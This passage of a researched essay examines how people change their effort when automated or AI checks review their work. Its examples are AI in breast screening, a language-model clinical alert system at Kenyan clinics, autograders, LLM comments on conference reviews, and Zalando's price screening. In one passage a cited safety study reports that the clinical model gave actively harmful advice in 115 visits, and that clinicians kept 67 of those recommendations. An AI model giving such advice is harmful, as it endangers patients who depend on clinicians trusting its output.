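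Eye tracking can show changes that total reading time does not. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, 12 radiologists looked directly at 9.5 per cent of the breast area with AI, compared with 11.1 per cent without it. They also spent longer looking at the area containing the cancer, and their overall accuracy improved. Searching less of the image was efficient as long as the AI pointed to the right place.

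In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced British readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent with AI. The researchers chose many of the cases because the AI had got them wrong, so the damage in ordinary screening would be much smaller.

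Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that the readers put less effort into searching these scans. Their eyes settled on fewer points per second, but the rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. That 6 per cent drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections. As with the circuit boards, the readers may have looked at the right place without noticing the abnormality, or they may have noticed something and been reassured when the AI didn't flag it.

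A safety net avoids that false reassurance because the radiologist commits to an answer before seeing the AI's result. Radiologists could still read less carefully because they expect a check, and a screening centre could measure this by switching the safety net on and off on a schedule they know in advance. OC Academy's *How AI Assistance Alters Routine Mammography Outcomes* (2026) describes a study that did this with ordinary AI assistance, giving it to four radiologists in alternate months. Reading times were almost identical, at 65.0 seconds with AI and 64.3 without. If a centre also saved each answer before the alert appeared, it could compare first readings made with and without a check to follow, and radiologists could not choose which scans were checked.

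## Clinics in Nairobi: an AI that reviews the clinician's notes

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship and treat everything from coughs to chest pain. While the officers type their notes, a system called AI Consult uses a language model to look for mistakes. Its warnings are similar to those of the safety net in German breast screening, but they cover the whole patient visit rather than one kind of oversight.

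*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that reviews the record as the clinician fills it in. A review starts whenever the clinician completes and leaves one of five parts of the record: the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The software sends everything recorded so far, with a summary of Kenyan guidelines, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which responds in about three seconds. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the entry or leave it alone. Any change starts another review.

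In one case, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old but overlooked anaemia in the blood results. After a red alert, the clinician added the missing diagnosis. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri had thought the baby just had a cold, but then listened to his heart and heard signs of a defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

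### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, handled by 57 clinicians with the alerts and 49 without. For clinicians without alerts, the software ran the same reviews but hid the results.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult, or that the study involved an AI tool. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, also rated the notes. The table covers the main period, from 1 March. Its first two columns are calculated from the published reductions.

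| | Errors without alerts | Errors with alerts | Reduction, rated by physicians | Reduction, rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 21.5% |

The physicians found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the alerts, but still found treatment errors in about half of visits. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* cautions that unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. This disagreement makes the size of the benefit less certain, but it can't easily explain why the group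 with the alerts did better, since the raters didn't know which group each visit came from.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. It funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting, and several of its employees were authors. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the company also advised on the tool's development. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much OpenAI's interest could have affected the comparison.

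Patients reported similar results in both groups. About eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those treated with AI Consult did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent of those treated without it (p = 0.234). Only about 40 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call.

### First versions of the notes

The hidden reviews let researchers compare first decisions made with and without the prospect of an alert, which was not possible in the breast screening studies. A visit "started red" if the first review of any part of the record was red, and was "left in red" if the last review of any part was red.

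| | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Started red, beginning of study | 45% | 45–50% |
| Started red, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |
| Left in red, beginning of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, end of study | 20% | 40% |

The share of visits that started red fell by 10 percentage points among clinicians who saw AI Consult's alerts and stayed about the same among those who saw none. If clinicians had come to rely on AI Consult to find their mistakes, the share should have risen among those who saw the alerts.

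Better first versions seem to account for about half of the final gap between the groups. Without alerts, 45 to 50 per cent of visits started red and 40 per cent ended red. If clinicians with alerts had cleared their first reds at the same rate as those without, about 30 per cent of their visits would have ended red, instead of 20 per cent. The calculation is rough because a visit can also start green and end red.

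Some of the improvement could have come from alerts earlier in the same visit. A clinician who adds a missing symptom after an alert may then choose a better treatment, so the first review of the treatment is less likely to be red. But Korom and colleagues found a similar decline when they looked only at the patient's history, which comes near the start of the visit.

The researchers conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. Of the 57 clinicians with AI Consult, 36 answered a survey. Some called it a learning tool, and one reported thinking harder about prescribing unnecessary medicines. The timing also fits learning, because the two groups started at nearly the same level. Clinicians who were only being more careful because they expected a check could have improved from the first day.

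However, the alerts were slow and unreliable in the first month, so clinicians may not have expected much from them. In March, Penda also began coaching clinicians with AI Consult and showing them how their left-in-red rates compared with those of their peers. This gave them a reason to take more care as well as a chance to learn. A clinician who avoided a red first review had no alert to deal with later, although the comparison did not directly penalise red first reviews.

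Penda could switch off the alerts for a few weeks, tell clinicians in advance, and continue the hidden reviews. This could show whether clinicians had learned from the alerts or had only been taking more care to avoid them. If they had learned, the first versions of their notes should stay better for a while; if not, the old mistakes should return quickly.

Learning could also hide some loss of effort, since clinicians who knew more could produce better first versions even if they checked their work less. The results therefore suggest only that any crowd-out over these 11 weeks was smaller than the improvement from learning, coaching and greater care.

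### Better care or better notes

The language model receives only the clinician's notes. A clinician who always asks about fever but rarely records the answer can avoid an alert by recording it, without treating the patient differently. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without.

The ratings give this explanation some support. Errors fell most in the history and examination, where fuller notes count most directly. GPT-4.1's ratings also showed a larger improvement than the physicians' ratings in both history and treatment. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be due to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Notes written to pass review by one OpenAI model would probably score well with another. But the two sets of ratings showed similar improvements in tests and diagnosis, so writing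 for the reviewer is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. The difference was small in visits with few reviews and grew with the number of reviews. Clinicians therefore seem to have spent most of the extra time responding to alerts, not working more slowly on their first attempt. This isn't certain, because responding to an alert also triggers another review.

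The physician raters never saw the patients either. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined each patient, drafted a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

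The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, and in 95 per cent of visits they said the feedback had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found something wrong with 64 per cent of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points (standard error 1.6).

For 59 patients selected for a second opinion, university doctors who read only the notes judged that the feedback had reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had examined these patients put the reduction at 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

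The university doctors may have been right about some of these cases. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, and more highly trained doctors may understand the long-term risks better. But laboratory tests also showed little benefit from the feedback. It led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and one of each was positive.

The Nigerian study does not show whether expecting feedback affected the first drafts, because the health workers knew that every draft would receive it. But it suggests that people who read only the notes can see an improvement that someone who has examined the patient does not. Some of the improvement in first versions at Penda could also be invisible to someone who had examined the patient.

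### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, reports results from all 16 Penda clinics in the trial that Michigan Public covered in July 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

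The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result partly because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group and 9 per cent of the others.

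The trial therefore did not show that patients benefited. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Co-author Bilal Mateen told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were each about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult as without it. As in Nigeria, the care improved less clearly than the notes. Clinicians gave antibiotics to 76 per cent of feverish patients with AI Consult and 79 per cent without it. The share of feverish patients who received the right treatment, which could mean no antibiotic, was 42 per cent with AI Consult and 46 per cent without it, a difference that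 could be due to chance.

The trial may understate what clinicians learn from AI Consult. It began four days after the 2025 study ended and assigned clinicians to new groups, so some of those without AI Consult had probably used it earlier that year. If they retained what they had learned from it, the two groups would have been more alike.

Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas Penda had coached and ranked clinicians in the earlier study. That difference may help explain why AI Consult lengthened visits in the earlier study but hardly affected them in the trial.

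### Ignored alerts and alert thresholds

Penda's first version of AI Consult, introduced in 2024, reviewed a visit only when the clinician pressed a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that clinicians used it in 22 per cent of visits over eight months, with use rising from 4 to 47 per cent. The paper warns that overconfident clinicians may not ask for help when they need it.

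Automatic reviews solved that problem, but clinicians could still ignore the results. In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians who saw alerts left almost as many visits with an unresolved red alert as those who did not see them. Some clinicians did not yet understand how serious a red alert was. Others wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicines. Technical faults also hid some alerts. An infant with low oxygen died that month after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

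Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after too many unhelpful ones. To limit it, Penda adjusted the instructions and examples it gave the language model. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Penda relaxed the standard for the patient's history, since meeting every request would have required far longer notes than its clinicians usually wrote. It also stopped alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics do not routinely take. In early testing, acknowledging one alert could trigger another review of an unfinished entry, causing repeated, pointless pop-ups until engineers fixed it.

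The effect of a threshold depends on how clinicians respond to the alerts. In a hypothetical example, a strict threshold flags 40 per cent of mistakes and clinicians correct three quarters of those, so the catch rate η is 30 per cent. A looser threshold flags 80 per cent, but clinicians are tired of alerts and correct only 30 per cent of the flagged mistakes, so the catch rate falls to 24 per cent.

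Many alerts still had little effect in the later trial. The expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28 per cent of cases.

Clinicians are sometimes right to ignore an alert. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting up all medicines. In that study, physicians found a diagnostic error in 46 per cent of visits where the last review of the diagnosis was red, so more than half of those diagnoses may have been acceptable. They also found treatment errors in 34 per cent of visits where the last review of the treatment was green.

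Ranking clinicians by how many visits they leave in red can therefore encourage them to take good warnings seriously, but it can also give them a reason to reword a note or change a sound treatment just to clear the alert.

### A warning compared with a binding reversal

Hawk-Eye's ruling replaced the line judge's call, whereas AI Consult returns the case to the clinician. Let s be the share of initial mistakes that trigger a warning, and h the share of those that the clinician then corrects. The catch rate η is s × h. If c is the trouble of revising a flagged decision and w is the loss from an uncorrected mistake, an initial mistake costs the clinician on average

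$$L = (1-sh)\,w + sh\,c$$

This is the formula for binding review, with c replacing r, which was how much a person minds being overruled. For a clinician, c is mostly extra work rather than embarrassment, and an alert can reduce that work by pointing to the problem. If fixing a flagged mistake is easier than avoiding it, the clinician has a reason to write a quick first version and wait for the alert.

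Penda's choice of timing also affected c. It first tried running the review when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and going back on it in front of the patient was uncomfortable. Earlier warnings are easier to act on, but they also mean that a careless first version has less serious consequences.

A clinician who expects to act on warnings but ignores them can do worse than one who gets no warnings. In the earlier worked example, a person without review gets 10 per cent of decisions wrong. Suppose that warnings flag 80 per cent of mistakes, and that revising a decision carries a loss of 10, compared with 100 for an uncorrected mistake.

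| | Initial error rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrects every flagged mistake, as expected | 17.2% | 3.4% |
| Corrects half, and expected to correct half | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| Corrects half, but expected to correct all | 17.2% | 10.3% |

In the last row, the clinician relaxes as if every warning would lead to a correction, but only half do. A binding system avoids this problem because it corrects the mistake even if the person isn't paying attention.

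Advisory review has two possible advantages. The clinician can collect new evidence before deciding again, as Njeri did by listening to the baby's heart. The clinician can also reject bad advice that, in a binding system, would replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

Clinicians have not been very good at telling good advice from bad. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the 2024 version of AI Consult. In 62 per cent of them, the clinicians did not change their notes. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In the Nigerian study, 53 per cent of the model's suggestions would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Among the suggestions health workers followed, the figure was only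 slightly higher, at 58 per cent.

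## Code, reviews and prices that a machine checks after submission

When an alert appeared, clinicians in Nairobi had to decide whether to rework their notes, sometimes after the patient had left the room. Programming teachers have deliberately changed the consequences of failing a check, so their courses show how people respond when those consequences become more severe.

An autograder is a program that runs a student's code against a set of tests and returns a mark. Many courses let students resubmit and count only the best mark, so students can look for mistakes by submitting their code and seeing whether the mark goes up instead of writing their own tests.

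The grader's result is also the student's mark, so a bug that its tests miss does the student no harm, and one that they find only means submitting again. In the formula for warnings, the catch rate is close to one, and the average loss from an initial mistake is roughly the trouble of resubmitting. If resubmitting is no trouble, students have little reason to test their code first, apart from wanting to learn.

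### Penalties for a falling mark

Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY*, studied a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia. Students worked in pairs on a program of about 1,000 lines, which an autograder checked with 42 tests. In autumn 2019, they could ask for their mark every 12 hours. Part of the mark depended on how much of the program their own tests covered, but coverage often lagged behind their other results. The researchers took this as a sign that students were using the autograder to check whether their code worked and writing tests afterwards.

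From January 2020, whenever a pair's score fell from one submission to the next, the course permanently deducted half of the drop from their final grade. A fall from 89 to 87, for example, meant a one-point deduction. The course did not penalize each pair's largest drop.

| | No penalty (163 pairs) | Penalty (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average submissions per pair | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2.0% |
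| Pairs with at least one drop | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median mark | 97% | 96% |
| Average mark | 92% | 82% |

The fall in submissions probably overstates the change in behaviour. The 2019 count includes every upload, even unfinished work that partners shared with each other. In 2020, the course removed the 12-hour wait and gave students some basic tests to run on unfinished code, so some activity may have moved elsewhere.

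Of the 241 students who answered an anonymous survey, 163 reported taking more care before submitting, and 83 said they had tested their own code more. Baniassad and colleagues couldn't check this against the students' tests, because they had stopped giving marks for test coverage and many students no longer handed their tests in.

The penalty also discouraged some useful submissions. Twelve groups said they had stopped at 90 to 95 per cent because a perfect mark was not worth the risk. Suppose a pair has 95 and expects a new version to score either 100 or, if something breaks, 75. They would gain 5 points if it succeeded and lose 10 if it failed, so they should submit only if they are at least two-thirds sure of success. But none of the twelve groups had yet had a drop, and their first would not have been penalised.

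Another group hesitated so long that it missed the deadline. The average mark fell by ten points while the median barely moved, so most of the loss was among pairs with lower marks. Penalties averaged only 1.5 points and can't directly explain the drop. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that trial and error had inflated the earlier marks. Weaker students may also have needed the feedback but become afraid to ask for it.

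### More correct first attempts

A penalty on submissions will reduce their number even if students take no more care over each one. The quality of the first submission is better evidence of care, because that submission is the student's initial decision. Butler and Herman (2023), in *First Try, No (Autograder) Warm Up*, measured the quality of first submissions in a computer architecture course at the University of Illinois.

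In spring 2022, students could make one submission every 12 hours without losing credit. In the autumn, they could submit whenever they liked, but only the first two submissions could earn full credit. The maximum credit fell with each later submission until it reached zero. Each assignment had a short first part worth 20 per cent of the mark and a harder second part worth 80 per cent.

In the second part, the share of correct first submissions rose in all eight assignments the researchers compared, and the increase was statistically significant in six. In one of them it went from 53 to 76 per cent. The average increase across the eight was about 15 percentage points, compared with about 4 in the first part, where only one assignment showed a significant change. Students had more marks to lose in the second part, which may explain their stronger response.

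Under the new rules, students still lost no marks if their first submission failed, because the second could also earn full credit. They only used up their spare attempt, but that seems to have been enough to change their behaviour.

The higher success rate doesn't prove that students tested more. With a 12-hour wait, it makes sense to submit an unfinished program early, since an unused attempt is wasted. Students started submitting earlier under that policy, and some said they did so to get more feedback. Removing the wait would have ended these early trials and so raised the share of correct first submissions, even if students tested no more. The new policy also offered a small bonus for finishing a day early, and the two groups took the course in different semesters.

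In a survey at the end of the autumn, 124 students compared the course with another that still used waiting times. Fifty-two of them said they had approached the assignments in the same way. Others said they reviewed and tested their code more, though some found the extra caution stressful or a waste of time. Before the course began, 166 of 248 students had said they would prefer the waiting policy.

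A later study, *Evaluation of Submission Limits and Regression Penalties to Improve Student Behavior* (2023), randomly assigned students taking a midterm exam on database design either a maximum number of submissions or unlimited submissions with a penalty for falling marks. Both rules reduced trial-and-error guessing and similar habits by up to 85 per cent compared with students in another semester who had no limits, though this comparison was not randomised. Students generally preferred the maximum.

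The three studies show that students respond to the consequences of failing an automatic check. None of them includes a class without an automatic grader, so they don't show how much students would have tested their work without one.

### Comments on peer reviews

Peer reviewers assess research papers, usually as volunteers. At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, a language model commented on reviews after reviewers submitted them, pointing out vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see the comments, which were not used in decisions about papers. Reviewers could ignore them without penalty.

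Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive LLM feedback (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). The feedback arrived about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review.

| | Not selected | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 22,364 | 22,467 |
| Average increase in review length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of authors' response | 807 words | 855 words |
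| Average length of reviewer's reply | 110 words | 116 words |

Reviewers revised 26.6 per cent of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4 per cent of the control group. The other selected reviews received no comments, usually because the system generated no suggestions and otherwise because its comments failed automatic quality tests. Even if reviewers revised none of those reviews, the revision rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4 per cent, so the comments raised the rate by at least 13 percentage points.

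Reviewers who revised their reviews after receiving comments lengthened them by an average of 80 words. Two AI researchers who did not know which version had been revised preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. Those cases came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60 per cent of the suggestions, so the typical improvement was probably smaller. Papers were accepted at similar rates whether or not any of their reviews had been selected to receive comments.

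These results concern what reviewers did after the check, not how carefully they wrote the first version. Reviewers presumably couldn't tell in advance which reviews the system would comment on, so if expecting comments made them less careful, it would have done so in both groups, and the comparison would not show it.

Reviewers with several papers might also have written later reviews differently after receiving comments on an earlier one. To find out, researchers would need to link each person's reviews and compare the first versions in order.

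The comments gave reviewers little reason to be less careful, because people adopted only about 18 per cent of the suggestions. Even if the system had found every fault and every suggestion had identified a real one, the catch rate would have been only 18 per cent. A reviewer who expected to adopt suggestions at the usual rate, and did not mind receiving them, would have kept at least 82 per cent of the original reason to be careful.

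Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had received AI comments and interviewed nine of them. The average response to a statement that the AI made them feel less accountable was 3.6 on a seven-point scale, slightly towards disagreement but not significantly different from neutral. This is weak evidence about effort, because people may not notice or admit that they have become less careful. The sample was also unusually cooperative, as 57 per cent said they had revised their review, about twice the rate in the full experiment.

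Some reviewers considered the job finished once they had submitted, and one told the interviewers, "Once I've finished writing, I won't go back and revise again." More experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes, and several people found the comments too general. Someone who never intends to revise has a good reason to get the first version right, so this reluctance may have helped keep first drafts careful, even though it made the comments less useful.

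### Captions written for a human or machine judge

Online workers in the caption experiment described earlier had no chance to revise, so a poor caption could cost them the $1 bonus. Those who expected ChatGPT to judge them worked faster and wrote more, but their captions were of lower quality for a given length.

Almog and colleagues had both ChatGPT and three graduate students grade every caption out of 9. The adjustment for length matters because the unadjusted grades show effects in different directions.

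| Average grade | Written for a human judge | Written for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's grades | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students' grades | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Graduate students graded captions about 1 point higher for an extra 100 characters, and ChatGPT graded them half a point higher. Among captions of equal length, both favoured those written for a person. An employer who values detail might still prefer the captions written for ChatGPT. Workers who kept their captions short for a human judge may have misunderstood what that judge wanted.

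The time saved is not good evidence of carelessness either, because workers judged by ChatGPT seem to have saved it by getting outside help more often, not by hurrying the captions they typed themselves. Workers pasted text into 20 per cent of the captions they wrote for ChatGPT and 10 per cent of those they wrote for a person. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long as those with it. When Almog and colleagues looked at pasted and unpasted captions separately, the difference in time between captions written for ChatGPT and those written for a person disappeared.

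Workers with a human judge rated how happy a high score would make them at 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for those judged by ChatGPT. This fits the earlier suggestion that people care more about a person's opinion than a machine's, although the survey asked only about praise.

Employers may accept some loss of quality because machine grading is much cheaper than human grading. ChatGPT graded all the captions for $11.67, plus about a day's work to set it up. The three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

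### Blocked price changes at Zalando

In their tennis paper, Almog and colleagues give the screening of price changes made by staff as an example of algorithmic review. The example comes from *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), which reports two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer.

An algorithm normally sets Zalando's discounts, separately for each country. Category managers, who specialise in particular kinds of clothing, can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. They may know about a new fashion trend that the algorithm has missed, but they propose the same discount for every country. These changes affected about 7 per cent of daily prices and 15 per cent of revenue.

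In the first experiment, software ranked the managers' price changes by their predicted effect on profit margins. Huelden and colleagues blocked a random selection from the worse half, leaving the algorithm's price in place. In the second, they blocked changes at random across all products, regardless of the prediction. The table shows the effect of blocking on products whose prices managers had tried to change.

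| | Worse half of changes | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and duration | 12 countries, 15 days | 8 countries, 13 days |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237 per cent increase is probably so large because these products would have made little profit otherwise, with some groups making a loss. In the second experiment, blocking the changes with better predictions reduced profit. Blocking those with worse predictions seemed to increase it, but not statistically significantly. Together, the experiments suggest that Zalando would do better to block only the changes with poor predictions than to block all of them or none.

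This recommendation assumes that managers would keep proposing the same changes once they knew about the screening. The experiments could not test that. Managers did not know about the first experiment, so they had no reason to behave differently. In both experiments, Huelden and colleagues randomly assigned groups of products within each country, not managers, so the same proposal could take effect in one country and be blocked in another. Any change in how managers made proposals would therefore have affected both screened and unscreened products.

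To see how managers might respond, suppose a good price change gains 100 and a bad one loses 100, and the manager cares about the result as much as the company does. Software blocks 80 per cent of bad changes and 10 per cent of good ones. The table shows the lowest chance of success at which a change is worth proposing.

| Cost to the manager of a blocked proposal | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
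| No screening | 50% |
| 0 | 18% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | 56% |

If managers lose nothing when a proposal is blocked, they have a reason to submit much weaker ideas and let the software sort them. This need not harm the company, since each extra proposal in the example still adds to expected profit after screening. But the company would lose if managers also studied each product less, or if the software was worse at judging the new proposals than the ones it had seen before. If managers strongly dislike having proposals blocked, they may instead hold back changes that would have helped.

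Zalando could measure the response by telling a random half of its managers that software will screen their proposals. It would then compare the number and quality of proposals from each half, including those the software blocked.

### How the price of a failed check affects the response

| Setting | Price of a failed check | Observed response |
|---|---|---|
| Grader that counts the best mark | A wait of up to 12 hours | Signs that students relied on the grader to test their code |
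| Grader with penalties or falling credit | Marks, or a spare attempt | Fewer submissions and more correct first attempts |
| Comments on ICLR reviews | None, or an optional revision | More revisions; effect on first drafts unknown |
| Captions | A lower rating and up to $1 | Lower quality for a given length than with a human judge |
| Price changes at Zalando | A blocked action | Staff's response unknown |

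The programming courses provide the best evidence here on the effect of the penalty for failing a check, because the teachers changed it while the task stayed much the same. Students appear to have taken more care when the penalty was larger, as the formula predicts. In the caption experiment, the financial penalty was fixed and only the judge changed, so the result concerns how people feel about the judge.

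The formula would predict that people took less care over first drafts at ICLR and Zalando, where a failed check had little consequence for them, but neither study measured this. The prediction is weaker for ICLR because reviewers left most of the faults uncorrected.

Raising the penalty has drawbacks. Some students gave up the chance of a better mark to avoid a penalty, and a manager who fears being blocked might likewise withhold a good idea. Close checking can also make people less willing to work hard. Almog and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Dickinson and Villeval in which people's effort fell once monitoring passed a certain level.

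Professional programmers now have something like an automatic grader when an AI system reviews their code before it goes into use. If the code fails the check, they usually only have to revise it, which suggests they might test less beforehand. But unlike students, who have nothing more to worry about once their code passes, programmers may have to deal with bugs that the AI reviewer misses and that reach users.

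Suppose such a bug costs the programmer 100 and fixing one that the reviewer has flagged costs 5. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of bugs and the programmer fixes all of those, each bug in the submitted code costs the programmer an average of 43 (40 from bugs that reach users and 3 from revisions). That is less than half the 100 it would cost without review, but far more than the 5 it would cost if the reviewer caught everything. If the reviewer catches 95 per cent, the average falls to about 10, and the programmer has little more reason to test the code first than a student with free resubmission.
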